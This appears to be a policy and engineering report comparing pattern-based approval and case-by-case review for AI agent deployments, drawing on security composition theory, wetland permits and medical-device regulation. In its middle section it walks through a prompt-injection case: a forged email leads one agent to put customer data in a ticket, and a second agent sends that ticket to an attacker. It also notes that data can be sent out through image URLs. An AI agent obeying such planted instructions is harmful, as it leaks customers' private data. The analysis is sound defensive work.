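Teams also care more about how long they wait for a review than about how much staff time it takes. A single reviewer might need ten working days per application on average, with applications arriving at random and review times varying widely. The standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of 10 working days before a review starts if the reviewer is busy half the time, and 190 if the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. Moving simple cases to a pre-approved pattern would therefore shorten the wait for difficult ones too. But hiring a second reviewer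 would cut the 190-day wait to about 3 days, so a long queue may only mean that the company has too few reviewers.

### One mistake copied 200 times

The averages don't show that the mistakes are distributed differently. Suppose each of 200 independent reviews has a 2% chance of missing a serious flaw. On average, about four flawed deployments would result. The chance of none is just under 2%, and the chance of ten or more is below 1%.

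Suppose instead that all 200 deployments use one pattern, which has a 2% chance of containing a flaw. The average is still four flawed deployments per company, but out of 100 such companies, two would have 200 each and the other 98 would have none. Managers at those 98 may reasonably conclude that the pattern is better than the old reviews.

Failures tend to cost a company more when they happen together. If the cost per failure stayed the same, the company would have no reason to care whether they came all at once or separately. But a security team that can investigate ten leaks in a week can't investigate 200, and an attacker who finds a way into one support agent can try it on every agent built to the same pattern. A regulator has more reason to worry than a single company, because one bad pattern could affect a whole industry.

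A shared flaw is easier to repair, though. Once someone discovers it, the company knows where all 200 copies are and can correct the pattern, whereas four unrelated flaws have to be found one at a time. The company can also try the pattern in ten deployments before starting the other 190. If a flaw has a 30% chance of appearing in any one deployment during the first month, a month-long trial will reveal it about 97% of the time. A trial works well for flaws that show up in ordinary use, but it does little against a weakness that stays hidden until an attacker looks for it.

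The comparison also assumes too much independence among the reviewers. People who share a checklist and the same training will share blind spots, and if none of them knows about prompt injection, all 200 reviews may miss it. There is also no reason for the error rates to be equal, since a company that spends 300 days on a pattern can test it far more thoroughly than a reviewer can test one agent in ten days. If that work lowered the chance of a flaw from 2% to 0.5%, the average number of flawed deployments would fall from four to one, although the worst case would still be 200. The match check adds its own errors when a checker passes a deployment that does not fit the pattern. The calculation also leaves out combination failure, because it treats deployments one by one.

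### Crowding at the edge

So far the model has treated applicants' plans as fixed, but people change their plans once they know where approval begins. Morse (2016), in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, contrasts a safe harbor with its opposite, a rule that marks certain conduct as unlawful and leaves the rest open. In Morse's example, reported by Texas Law, if lobbyists learn that nobody will question them for spending up to $10 on food and drink for an official, they will tend to spend exactly $10.

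Suppose a pre-approved pattern covers agents that issue refunds of up to $100. A team that wanted a $250 limit lowers it to $100 to avoid a full review. Another team that had planned a $30 limit may raise it to $100 because that amount is already approved. Whether the company ends up more exposed depends on how many teams started above $100 and how many started below it. A rule that only prohibited refunds above $100, called a "sure shipwreck", would still lead the first team to lower its limit, but it would give the second team no new assurance about raising its own.

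In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) derive the same crowding formally. Their model has a user, a company that provides an AI agent, and a platform where the user has an account. The parties must decide how much to invest before they know how they will divide the gains. If the platform can block the agent at will, the provider invests little, because the platform could shut it out after the money is spent. If the user can always let the agent in, the provider ignores some of the risk to others. Under certification, the platform cannot refuse an agent merely for being automated if it meets a published risk standard. When that standard demands more than the provider would otherwise do, the provider invests just enough to pass.

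Crowding at the edge of a standard does not have to be a bad result. In Zhang and Xu's simulation, the provider's investment is 1.01 under platform control, 1.08 under user control and 1.96 with certification, against an ideal of 1.89. The welfare loss relative to the ideal falls from 19.5% under platform control to 9.5% with certification. So where the standard is set matters more than the crowding. Certification beats both alternatives only for standards in about 17% of the range considered, and providers would not accept even the best standard without help, such as a subsidy. Zhang and Xu chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from real platforms, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

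### People left outside

A safe harbor can also harm people who do not fit it. In *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, Morse (2025) argues that such harm is especially likely when an intermediary applies the safe harbor, because intermediaries want to save monitoring costs, avoid uncertainty and satisfy several groups at once. For example, an employer that rejects everyone E-Verify fails to confirm saves the cost of training staff to check other documents. A rejected applicant may be entitled to work but have gone unconfirmed because of a misspelled name.

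Texas Law adds an example from college sport. In the 1990s the US Department of Education said it would treat a college as nondiscriminatory if the ratio of women to men among its athletes was close to the ratio in its student body. Colleges created more places for women, but some also cut men's teams to reach the ratio. They tended to drop wrestling and gymnastics, which had fewer powerful supporters than football.

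Reviewers, platforms and insurers could all act as intermediaries for AI agents. An employee with a disability might need an agent that clicks and types for them, and that agent might fit no pattern because it controls the whole screen. A security team that handles only pattern requests may never look at it. Morse advises intermediaries to apply safe harbors flexibly. For a company, this would mean keeping enough reviewers for unusual cases and giving up some of the saving.

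### Who applies for protection

Protection from liability is worth most to the companies most likely to cause an accident. Suppose a certificate costs $20,000 and removes a company's liability for an accident that would cost it $2 million. A careful company with a 0.2% chance of an accident would save $4,000 on average, so it would not apply. A careless company with a 3% chance would save $60,000, so it would. The certified companies would then be more dangerous than the uncertified ones, an outcome economists call adverse selection.

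Zhang and Xu predict the opposite. In their model, the providers that certify are those that can meet the standard more cheaply. They add that this sorting is useful only if the standard reflects real risk. In the example above, a careless company that had to spend $50,000 on repairs to pass would pay $70,000 in total for a benefit of $60,000, so it would not seek certification.

The certifier's error rate largely determines which prediction holds. If the careless company could skip the repairs and still pass half the time, it would gain $30,000 on average for a $20,000 fee, so it would apply. It would stay away only if its chance of wrongly passing were below one in three. Other benefits also change who applies. For example, registration under the AI AGENT Act would open large platforms to an agent, which careful companies want as much as careless ones do. Privacy seals for websites offer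 a real-world test of the prediction.

The same incentive exists inside a company, even without liability protection. A team that expects a full review to go badly has the most to gain from describing its agent so that it seems to fit the pattern. If the checker takes the team's word, the check will be weakest for these agents.

### Protection that depends on conduct

Several 2026 proposals try to avoid rewarding careless applicants by making protection depend on what an agent or its developer does. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that a company post a bond before running an agent. The company's liability would be capped at the bond while the agent stays within a verified set of limits, and uncapped if it operates outside them. The agent's hardware would accept only a signed licence with a fixed computing budget and an expiry date, and would produce evidence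 of which model ran and whether it used only listed tools.

The hardware can't establish whether the agent did any harm. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor or something like a court has to decide that, and they provide for challenges and appeals. They think the scheme suits cases where the outcome is plain, such as whether an electricity grid stayed up, but not those where harm is diffuse, delayed or disputed. A support agent could mention a customer's illness in the wrong draft without exceeding its technical limits.

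The cap also gives the company less reason to take care. With a $1 million bond and a possible harm of $5 million, a precaution that lowers the chance of harm by one percentage point is worth $50,000 to society but only $10,000 to the company, so the company would skip it if it cost $30,000. The bond would go only to harmed people who had paid to register an objection beforehand, which leaves out anyone who did not foresee the harm.

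*Acting with AI* (2026) would base protection on design. A developer would meet the standard of reasonable care if the agent's interface and structure enforced certain habits of joint planning, such as asking for confirmation at important steps and logging how far the agent drifted from its task. The paper argues that most judges and juries lack the expertise to assess an AI system's outputs. A checker can easily see whether there is a confirmation step, but the step doesn't guarantee careful review, since an employee may be clearing four hundred drafts a day. The paper would still treat the design as defective if a user let an agent send replies on its own and it invented and sent a defamatory claim, unless the design had narrower permissions, specific warnings or a fresh check with the user before that point.

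*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes reduced penalties or immunity for leading AI companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exclusions for some serious or bad-faith cases. Like ordinary liability, this would encourage companies to look for problems that the approved pattern doesn't cover. Vague exclusions would weaken this incentive, since a company unsure whether it qualified for leniency might not disclose a violation.

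All of these depend on evidence of what an agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes some tools for collecting and acting on that evidence, including identifiers for individual agents, activity logs, and OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents, which freezes an agent if its supervisor disconnects. Better tools would reduce m, the cost of a match check, and make the check harder to fool.

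### Who should certify

Platforms know their own systems best, and a bad agent harms them directly. They lose much less by refusing a good agent, and may even gain by doing so if it competes with their own products. Zhang and Xu warn that certification controlled by a platform without outside review can become a barrier to entry. They want published standards, refusals based on evidence, and a right of appeal.

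Government officials have no product to protect, but they usually get more blame for an accident than for a delay. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that regulation often moves too slowly to shape incentives in AI markets, and favours independent certifiers. It says certification is feasible because the leading labs already produce much of the evidence, such as evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records, which now needs to be standardised and verified. That may be true for certifying a lab or a model, but this evidence helps much less with certifying a deployment, because a lab's records do not cover the facts specific to each customer's office.

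Independent certifiers have the opposite weakness to platforms. They lose a client when they refuse one, which gives them a reason to be lenient. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a Connecticut law signed in June 2026 creates a pilot in which the state sets objectives and independent organisations assess AI systems against them. In theory this is the best of the arrangements, because certifiers can't lower the objectives to please clients. They could still test leniently, though, and to catch that the state would have to re-examine some certified systems itself.

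Chandra and colleagues would give the people affected by an agent part of the decision on whether it runs. Supporters and objectors contribute money, and the formula gives more weight to the number of contributors than to the amounts. It adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each score 100, and one objector who gives 36 scores 36, so the agent runs even though the objector gave more than the five supporters combined. The vote measures whether people want the agent, not whether it is safe, so a certified safety limit, which someone still has to set, overrides it.

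### What has to be measured

Theory shows which quantities to compare but doesn't supply their values. A company can get F, r and m from its own timesheets, including the cost of keeping the pattern up to date, and can count how many applications fit the pattern. The difference in missed risks is much harder to measure, and the result depends heavily on it. To distinguish a 2% rate of bad deployments from a 3% rate with the usual statistical reliability, a company would need about 3,800 deployments under each method, which would take 19 years for each at 200 deployments a year.

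Giving full reviews to deployments that have already passed the match check is more efficient, but it still takes a lot of time. Suppose a company did this for all 200 and found two serious problems. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, so the pattern's break-even point could be anywhere from about 200 to about 6,000 days lost per bad deployment. The reviews would take 2,000 days, more than the pattern saved in its first year. Reviewing a random sample of 50 would take 500 days, and if the true rate were 1%, it would find no serious problems about 60% of the time.

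## Theory: why approved parts can make an unsafe whole

A company could give every deployment a full review and still suffer a combination failure if each review covered only one deployment. Computer-security researchers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to build large secure systems from smaller, already verified ones. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two secure systems can become insecure when connected.

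*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives a small example with two machines. Each machine receives secret messages, sends its own secret messages at unpredictable times, and counts both kinds. When it stops, it publicly announces whether the total was odd or even. An outsider who hears "even" learns nothing about the messages it received, because the machine could always have sent one more message and changed the result.

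Now connect the machines so that each receives what the other sends. If they exchange four messages and nobody else sends anything, both count four and announce "even". If somebody also sends the left machine one secret message, it counts five and announces "odd", while the right machine still announces "even". An outsider who hears two different announcements knows that somebody sent a secret message. The leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues point out that people can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

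*Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a device that leaks a secret when one of its outputs is fed back into it. The device scrambles a secret bit by combining it with a second secret input and a random bit, then publishes the result. It also sends a copy of the random bit out on a secret channel. If an engineer connects that channel to the second input, the device adds the same random bit twice, the two copies cancel, and the public output is the original secret bit.

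Both examples involve feedback, where what a system sends out comes back to affect it. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, worked out which secrecy properties still hold when systems are connected in different ways. Most hold when systems run side by side or when one feeds the next in a chain, but far fewer hold when the systems form a loop. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs can't affect what outsiders see, and gave a method for preserving it with feedback. Agents that answer each other's messages form a loop, so they are the harder case.

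### Telephone services that conflicted

Parts can also conflict without leaking anything. Telephone engineers call this feature interaction, and Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, describes a common household example. Call Waiting lets a customer switch to a second caller by briefly pressing the hook, a signal called a flash. Three-Way Calling uses the same flash to add a third person to a call. If Nancy is talking to Greg when John rings and she flashes, she might want to switch to John or put all three on one call, and the exchange can't determine which. The network usually solved this by turning one feature off while the other was active.

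Griffeth examined eight common features and found specified interactions in 20 of the 28 possible pairs. Some pairs had several, for a total of 37 interactions. Engineers had already decided what should happen in these cases, so the 20 pairs were not necessarily harmful. Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* also stresses that some interactions are helpful and that the boundary between good and bad ones is often subjective.

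Agents could easily conflict in the same way. Suppose one agent closes any support ticket after seven days without a reply, and another sends customers a reminder after ten days if their ticket is still open. Each works well alone, but together they ensure that no customer ever gets a reminder. Neither team's tests would show why.

### The support agent gets a partner

Suppose a company has approved two patterns. Under Pattern A, an agent reads incoming mail and customers' account records and writes tickets for staff, but has no tool for sending messages. Under Pattern B, an agent sends routine messages, such as delivery updates, and has no access to private data. A team later tells the Pattern B agent to take its jobs from the queue where the Pattern A agent puts its tickets, so customers hear back sooner.

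A stranger forges a customer's email address and writes to the support inbox. The message asks for a ticket containing the customer's phone number and recent orders, marked for sending to a different address. The Pattern A agent treats this as an instruction, looks up the record and writes the ticket. The Pattern B agent then sends it. The Pattern A agent has no sending tool and the Pattern B agent can't open an account record, so both would pass a match check of their tools and permissions. The original support-agent pattern forbade connections to other agents, but a team might not think of a work queue as a connection.

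*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the general rule behind this theft. An attacker can steal data if an agent has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Language models can't reliably tell their owner's instructions from instructions in an email, so the safe course is to remove one of the three. An agent can send data out without an obvious sending tool, for example by loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen data. Willison notes that vendors usually fix these flaws quickly in their own products but can't protect users who mix tools from different sources.

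Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design limit. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers harm inside the company, such as deleting records.

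Pattern A seems to have the first two properties, and Pattern B has the ability to send. Each agent satisfies the rule on its own, but the queue gives the pair all three properties. A strict reviewer could object that Pattern A already breaks the rule by itself, because writing to a shared queue changes something. That reading would have caught the problem, but it would also require supervision for almost any agent that reads mail and customer records and writes anything down.

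The direction of the connection matters too. If the Pattern B agent only wrote delivery reports into the queue and the Pattern A agent only read them, the stranger's instruction would have no route from the account record to the outside. Meta similarly lets a single agent browse the web and then open internal systems, provided it permanently loses its ability to communicate before opening them. So a reviewer can tell from the pair's permissions that a theft may be possible, but still has to trace the path to find out whether it is.

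In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) models the problem mathematically. A system has a set of capabilities, and rules determine which further capabilities follow from them. A set is safe if no chain of rules leads from it to something forbidden. The smallest failure has three elements: reading private data, sending messages, and a forbidden leak that requires both. Each of the first two is safe alone, but together they make the leak possible. Such failures depend on rules that require more than one capability. If every rule needed only one, anything two agents could do together would already be possible for one of them.

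Spera acknowledges that logicians and security engineers have known about this kind of failure for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Most such steps are harmless. Spera gives the example of booking a flight, which needs both a price and a visa check. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many combinations are dangerous, but it suggests that companies can't avoid the problem by banning such steps.

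### Too many combinations to review

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of patterns. If reviewing one combination took ten days, the same as the full review in the earlier calculation, the work would be:

| Patterns | Pairs | Triples | Days to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,650 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 13,300 |

Even this leaves out groups of four or more and pairs of agents built to the same pattern. For example, two refund agents that are each allowed to pay a customer up to $100 can together pay $200.

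Two approved agents can also do far more in combination than their separate reviews covered. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) describes each agent skill, a reusable package of abilities, by all the orders in which an agent could use them. A skill with three abilities allows 15 sequences if the agent uses each ability at most once. Reviewing two such skills separately covers 30 sequences, but an agent with both can produce 1,956.

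Most combinations are harmless because most agents share nothing that would let one affect another. An agent that books meeting rooms will probably never affect one that translates manuals. Suppose that, of ten patterns, two resemble Pattern A, three resemble Pattern B, and five only read private data. Only 6 of the 45 pairs contain the whole trifecta, and they are dangerous only if something connects them in the right direction. Of the 120 triples, 39 contain the trifecta, but each includes at least one of those six pairs, so a company that controlled the pairs would also have dealt with the triples.

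Checking pairs isn't always enough, though. If three patterns only read private data, three only read outside text and four only send messages, no pair has all three properties, but 36 triples do. Harmful combinations may not be rare either. Of the 28 pairs of Griffeth's telephone features, 20 interacted when all the features shared one line and a few signals. Agents that share a customer database or an inbox may be more like those features than like the room-booking agent and the translator.

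A computer can't test everything either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent is safe, a checker would have to know whether the harmless program finishes, and no method can answer that question for every program. Limits on memory and running time make the problem solvable in principle, but it is still enormous. For example, if an agent's memory holds ten entries with ten possible values each, a checker that can only observe its behaviour may have to test about ten billion situations.

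This result applies to agents in general, whether they are approved through patterns or case by case. A company can still prove something simple about a restricted agent, for example that an agent with no network access can't send email. Patterns made of hard restrictions like this are therefore worth more than patterns that describe how the agent should behave.

### When approved parts do add up

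One way to make combinations safe is for each agent's approval to state what it assumes about the agent's inputs and what it guarantees about the agent's outputs. Pattern B was safe under its designers' assumption that the agent would never receive private data. Pattern A guarantees nothing about its tickets. Anyone who compared the two statements before connecting the queue would see that Pattern A doesn't guarantee what Pattern B assumes.

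The company could fix this by limiting the queue to a ticket number and a choice of five standard messages, and having the mail server fill in the customer's address on file. A hijacked Pattern A agent could still signal something through its choice of message, which security engineers call a covert channel. But each choice carries only about 2.3 bits, so sending a 16-digit number would take 23 messages, all of which would go to the real customer. The drawback is that the agents could send customers only those five messages.

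The US government's *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* offers a second method, restricting where information may go. It covers networks of computer systems that officials have approved separately, each for a stated range of secrecy levels. Under its Interconnection Rule, a system may send information only to a system whose range includes the information's level or a higher one. A system that can't be trusted to keep levels apart must label everything it sends with the highest level in its range until a person reviews the information.

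An agent built on a language model belongs in that last group, because anything it reads may influence anything it writes. All tickets from the Pattern A agent would then count as private, and the rule would keep those tickets from the Pattern B agent, which is not approved for private data.

The guideline warns that checking each connection is not enough. Under the old US rules, a system with a certain security rating could handle Unclassified to Secret data, or Confidential to Top Secret, but no system could handle both Unclassified and Top Secret. *Multilevel Security* shows how two approved systems can together break this limit. One handles Unclassified and Secret data, the other handles Secret and Top Secret, and they exchange Secret data. The connection obeys the Interconnection Rule, but the network now handles everything from Unclassified to Top Secret. An attacker who breaks both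 systems can move Top Secret data to the Unclassified side. The guideline therefore calls for a "global view", which requires knowing the approved range of every system on the network. Katsikas and Spinellis describe algorithms that search a network for this problem, so a company wouldn't have to find every such path by hand.

Some stronger properties still hold however the parts that have them are connected. One is restrictiveness, which roughly requires that secret inputs never change anything that could affect later public outputs. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting two restrictive machines produces another restrictive machine. This property would be very hard to prove for a language model that reads both private records and strangers' mail. It might be provable for the ordinary software around the model, such as a queue that accepts only ticket numbers.

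Information-flow rules have also worked poorly in everyday use. *Multilevel Security* reports that files on systems that enforce them tend to end up with higher secrecy labels than they need, and can collect so many labels that no single user may open them. Most government systems now run at a single level. A company that labelled every agent's output as private would probably have the same problem, and staff would start asking for exceptions.

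A third method is to assess the permissions of all connected agents together. Spera proposes listing the smallest unsafe sets of capabilities once, then checking each connected group's combined capabilities against the list. Compiling the list can be very hard in general, but each later check is fast. A company worried only about data theft could begin with one entry, the trifecta, and run the check whenever somebody connects two agents.

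The check finds only the dangers on the list. It would stop the Pattern A and Pattern B agents from sharing a queue, but it would miss the budgeting agent that cancels the subscription holding a household's tax records, unless someone had thought to list that kind of loss. It also doesn't verify whose request an agent is carrying out. OpenAI tells security teams to verify this because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. In the example, the Pattern B agent uses its own valid credential to do what a stranger asked.

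In Spera's model, every part of a safe combination is also safe, and *Runaway Reaction* proves the same for skills. If reviewers examined six connected patterns as a group and found them safe, they would also have cleared the 15 pairs and 20 triples within the group. But this assumes that each pattern only adds abilities. If one of the six agents checks the others' outgoing messages, taking it out removes a safeguard, and the remaining five may be dangerous.

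### Reusable safety arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes templates and patterns for writing these arguments about AI, and calls the approach "systematic, composable, and reusable". But a company that combines approved agents and approved arguments does not necessarily get assurance for the whole system.

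Lee and colleagues define a safety-case pattern as a reusable fragment of an argument, for example one that uses attack tests to support a claim. These patterns are "composable" only in the sense that a developer can combine several into one case about one system. Nothing about the format makes it valid to combine the cases for two systems.

In the support-agent example, the safety case for Pattern A could include the claim that the agent can't send messages, with its configuration as evidence. The case for Pattern B could include an equally well-supported claim that the agent has no access to private data. Both claims are still true after the team connects the queue, but they don't show that the pair can't leak. That would take a further argument about what passes through the queue, which neither case contains. Safety-case patterns would help if they required every case to include a section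 on connections, with the assumptions and guarantees written down. That section would make it clear that the argument was missing, but someone would still have to supply it.

### Whether individual review would notice

Case-by-case review can miss the same problem, since it also examines one deployment at a time. A reviewer of the Pattern A agent might ask who reads its tickets. If only employees read them at the time, approval is reasonable. Months later, the reviewer of the Pattern B agent sees a simple messaging tool that takes jobs from a queue, and must think to ask what else writes to that queue.

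Suppose the two reviewers work independently, and each has a 30% chance of tracing the queue to everything connected to it. If the plans include both agents and the connection when the reviews take place, the chance that at least one reviewer finds the problem is 51%. If the Pattern B agent arrives later, only its reviewer can find the problem, so the chance is 30%. If a team connects the queue after both approvals, the chance is zero unless the change triggers a new review.

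Individual reviewers have the advantage of being able to look at the actual queue and ask the staff how they use it, while a pattern's author, writing before either deployment exists, can only set a general condition on connections. But patterns make the combinations easier to analyse. Two hundred individually designed deployments make 19,900 pairs, each of which could differ in some important way, while 200 deployments built from twenty patterns make only 190 pairs of different patterns and twenty pairs of the same one. The company still needs an accurate record of which agents are connected, and someone has to be responsible for the queue, which in the example belongs to neither team.

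## Regulatory records: permits, medical devices and privacy seals

US regulators have used both quick and full approval for decades, and their records provide figures for some of the quantities that theory leaves open. The Army Corps of Engineers issues both general and individual permits for building in wetlands. The FDA clears most medical devices because they resemble devices already on sale, and examines the riskiest ones much more fully. Private certifiers have sold privacy seals to websites since the late 1990s, and US law protects companies that join approved programs for children's sites.

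### How long a wetland permit takes

Anyone who wants to put soil, rock or concrete into a federally protected river or wetland needs authorisation from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps reviews a single project before issuing an individual permit. A nationwide permit is a general permit that covers a category of work, such as boat ramps, utility lines or bank repairs. The 57 nationwide permits now in force took effect on March 15, 2026 and expire after five years, according to the Corps' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026). The law requires each category to consist of similar activities that do minimal harm, individually and in total.

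In some categories, a landowner who meets the conditions can start work without notifying anyone. In others, the landowner must first send a notice, and an engineer in one of the Corps' 39 district offices checks the project. The engineer can add conditions, such as a ban on work in certain months, or require an individual permit instead. If the engineer does not reply within 45 days of receiving a complete notice, work can usually begin. If the project might affect an endangered species or a historic property, work cannot begin until the landowner receives a written answer.

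In the 2024 fiscal year, the Corps took an average of 55 days to process a notice under a nationwide permit and 253 days to process a standard individual permit. The economists David Sunding and David Zilberman had reported much longer times in 2002, because they counted from the day an applicant began preparing. Justice Antonin Scalia quoted their averages in the Supreme Court's lead opinion in *Rapanos v. United States* (2006):

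| Measure | Nationwide permit | Individual permit |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's total time (2002 study) | 313 days | 788 days |
| Applicant's cost (2002 study) | $28,915 | $271,596 |
| Corps' processing time (fiscal 2024) | 55 days | 253 days |

The costs exclude design changes and mitigation (work to offset the damage). Sunding (2005), *Response to “Environmental Regulations and the Housing Market”*, divides the 788 days into 383 for preparing the application and 405 for waiting after submission. The Corps put the average at 127 days. Sunding attributes most of the gap to a "completion game", in which months or years can pass before the Corps accepts an application as complete and ready for review. A company could make its own review times look shorter in the same way, by sending applications back for more detail and restarting the count.

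An individual permit took 4.6 times as long as a nationwide one by the Corps' count but 2.5 times as long by the applicants' count, presumably because applicants had to prepare drawings and site studies for either kind. A faster decision therefore shortens the whole process by less than the official figures suggest. But the 55-day average omits landowners who had no wait because they didn't have to send a notice and didn't send one.

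The 2002 figures are old, but people still rely on them. Mondaq's *David Sunding's Research Cited in Supreme Court's Decision* reports that Chief Justice John Roberts cited the individual-permit averages in the 2016 Hawkes case. The Corps' own average for individual permits has doubled since then, from 127 days to 253, if it calculated both the same way.

The bigger problem is that the two kinds of permit cover different projects. According to the government's brief in Hawkes, 90% to 95% of proposed activities fit an existing general permit. Biber and Ruhl argued that general permits suit small risks. Individual permits are therefore left for the large and contentious projects. A boat ramp that was approved in 55 days under a general permit might have taken 100 days under individual review rather than 253.

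Comparing projects just below and just above a size limit would be fairer, but developers change their plans to get below it. The Corps sees this as a benefit, arguing that the shorter wait gives developers a strong reason to do less damage. Someone who had planned to fill 0.6 acres of wetland, for example, may fill only half an acre. This crowding at the edge probably helps here, at least where the developer started above the limit.

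### Small walls and long pipelines

Biber and Ruhl's article drew replies from lawyers who had worked with these permits. Benn and Fewell (2016), in *Comment on The Permit Power Revisited*, welcomed a shift to general permits as "the wave of the future", though they preferred individual permits for sources that could do more harm. Both had held senior posts in the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) water office. Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, accepted the case in theory but objected that agencies such as the Corps "often abuse general permits". Two of the three were attorneys at the Southern Environmental Law Center.

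Environmental lawyers' complaint about Nationwide Permit 13 shows how a general permit can go wrong. The permit covers bank stabilisation, including the walls landowners build to stop their shore from eroding. The 2021 version let a landowner protect up to 500 feet of bank without notifying the Corps, within limits on the amount of fill and the type of site. One wall on a 100-foot lot does little damage, but walls reflect waves onto neighbouring land, which gives the neighbours a reason to build their own. Walls also stop marshes from moving inland as the water rises. A mile of shore holds about 53 such lots, so owners could wall off the whole mile without anyone having to notify the Corps.

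The environmental group NRDC makes a similar objection to the general permit for oil and gas pipelines in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*. It points out that one pipeline could run for hundreds of miles and cross hundreds of water bodies. The Corps has long treated separate and distant crossings as separate projects, so each one can meet the size limit no matter how many there are.

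The Corps replies that it examines cumulative harm at three levels: nationally when it writes a permit, regionally when it decides on local conditions, and again when an engineer answers a notice. It can suspend a permit in a region where the harm is building up. But the national analysis has to be "predictive in nature", since the Corps finishes it before anyone uses the permit. The Corps also tracks the projects it has confirmed in a database, but the database wouldn't include walls that nobody reported. The Corps' reply is therefore least reassuring about walls that need no notice.

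Many commenters on the 2026 permits also doubted that the categories were similar enough to share a permit. The Corps says it reads "similar in nature" broadly to keep the program practical. A company could be tempted to read its agent patterns just as broadly, because a pattern for "customer communication" would save more reviews than one limited to drafts that an employee sends.

Individual permits have sometimes addressed combinations of local conditions that a general permit for a whole category of facilities would miss. While the EPA was preparing an air permit for a power plant in Arecibo, Puerto Rico, residents worried about lead because there was also a battery recycling facility nearby. The applicant did more analysis and volunteered to install a lead monitor. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulators wrote an individual permit for the Kendall Station power plant with a solution that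 a general permit for power plants would be unlikely to include. The plant released less heat into the Charles River by sending its steam to Boston to heat buildings.

These cases don't show how often harm is missed under either kind of permit. The wetland record is good evidence that general permits are faster, but it offers little evidence on whether they allow more damage. Most of the pressure is to make permitting faster. A day after the new permits took effect, the Corps asked for ideas on making the program more efficient, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

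### Approval by resemblance

Most medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one or more devices already on sale, which the FDA calls predicates. The FDA reviews each application, but mainly to check that the new device matches the earlier one closely enough, so the earlier product serves the purpose of a written pattern. The alternative for high-risk devices is premarket approval, in which the manufacturer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

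The 510(k) route is quicker than premarket approval. In the first half of 2026, 510(k) clearance took about 156 days on average and premarket approval about 599, according to analysts at the investment bank BTIG cited by MedTech Dive (2026). The premarket average covers only 23 approvals, and a few outliers raised it. A year earlier it was about 402 days. The FDA's draft agreement with industry sets a goal of 285 days for premarket approval. MedTech Dive also reports that the goal for 510(k) decisions falls from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032. The 156-day average for 510(k) clearance is longer than either of those goals.

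These times exclude the trials that come before an application, so the manufacturer's real saving is probably larger. The times are also for very different products. In 2025 the FDA granted 3,238 510(k) clearances and 41 original premarket approvals, according to Emergo by UL's *US FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report*.

### The missing denominator

In 2011 Diana Zuckerman and colleagues published a study of devices that the FDA recalled from 2005 to 2009 because they could cause serious health problems or death. Of the 113 recalls, 80 were of devices cleared through 510(k), 21 of devices with premarket approval, and 8 of devices exempt from review. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, reports the 510(k) share as 71%.

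The figure sounds damning, but it means little without the share of all devices that came through the same route. The review also gives counts from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, for 2003 to 2007. They allow a rough calculation:

| Route | Approvals, 2003–2007 | Highest-risk recalls, 2005–2009 | Recalls per 100 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | about 12,100 | 80 | 0.7 |
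| Premarket approval, original applications | about 170 | 21 | 12 |
| Premarket approval, including later changes | about 840 | 21 | 2.5 |

The years don't match, and many of the recalled devices must have reached the market before 2003, so the rates are only approximate. Still, the 510(k) route produced well over 90% of approvals and 71% of the worst recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with better data, covering 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. The 510(k) route accounted for 97% of the recalled devices, but at any given time a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely as a 510(k) device to be recalled, and 7.3 times as likely to have a high-risk recall.

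Premarket approval handles products such as heart implants, where a small fault can kill, while 510(k) also handles scalpels, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that full review makes devices more dangerous. The averages also vary within a route. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 6.2% of the plastic-surgery devices cleared through 510(k) had a recall, but only 0.3% had one in the most serious class. A company would have the same difficulty interpreting its incident log. If 97% of its agent incidents came from pattern-approved deployments, those deployments would have a higher incident rate than the rest if they made up half of all deployments, but a lower one if they made up 99%.

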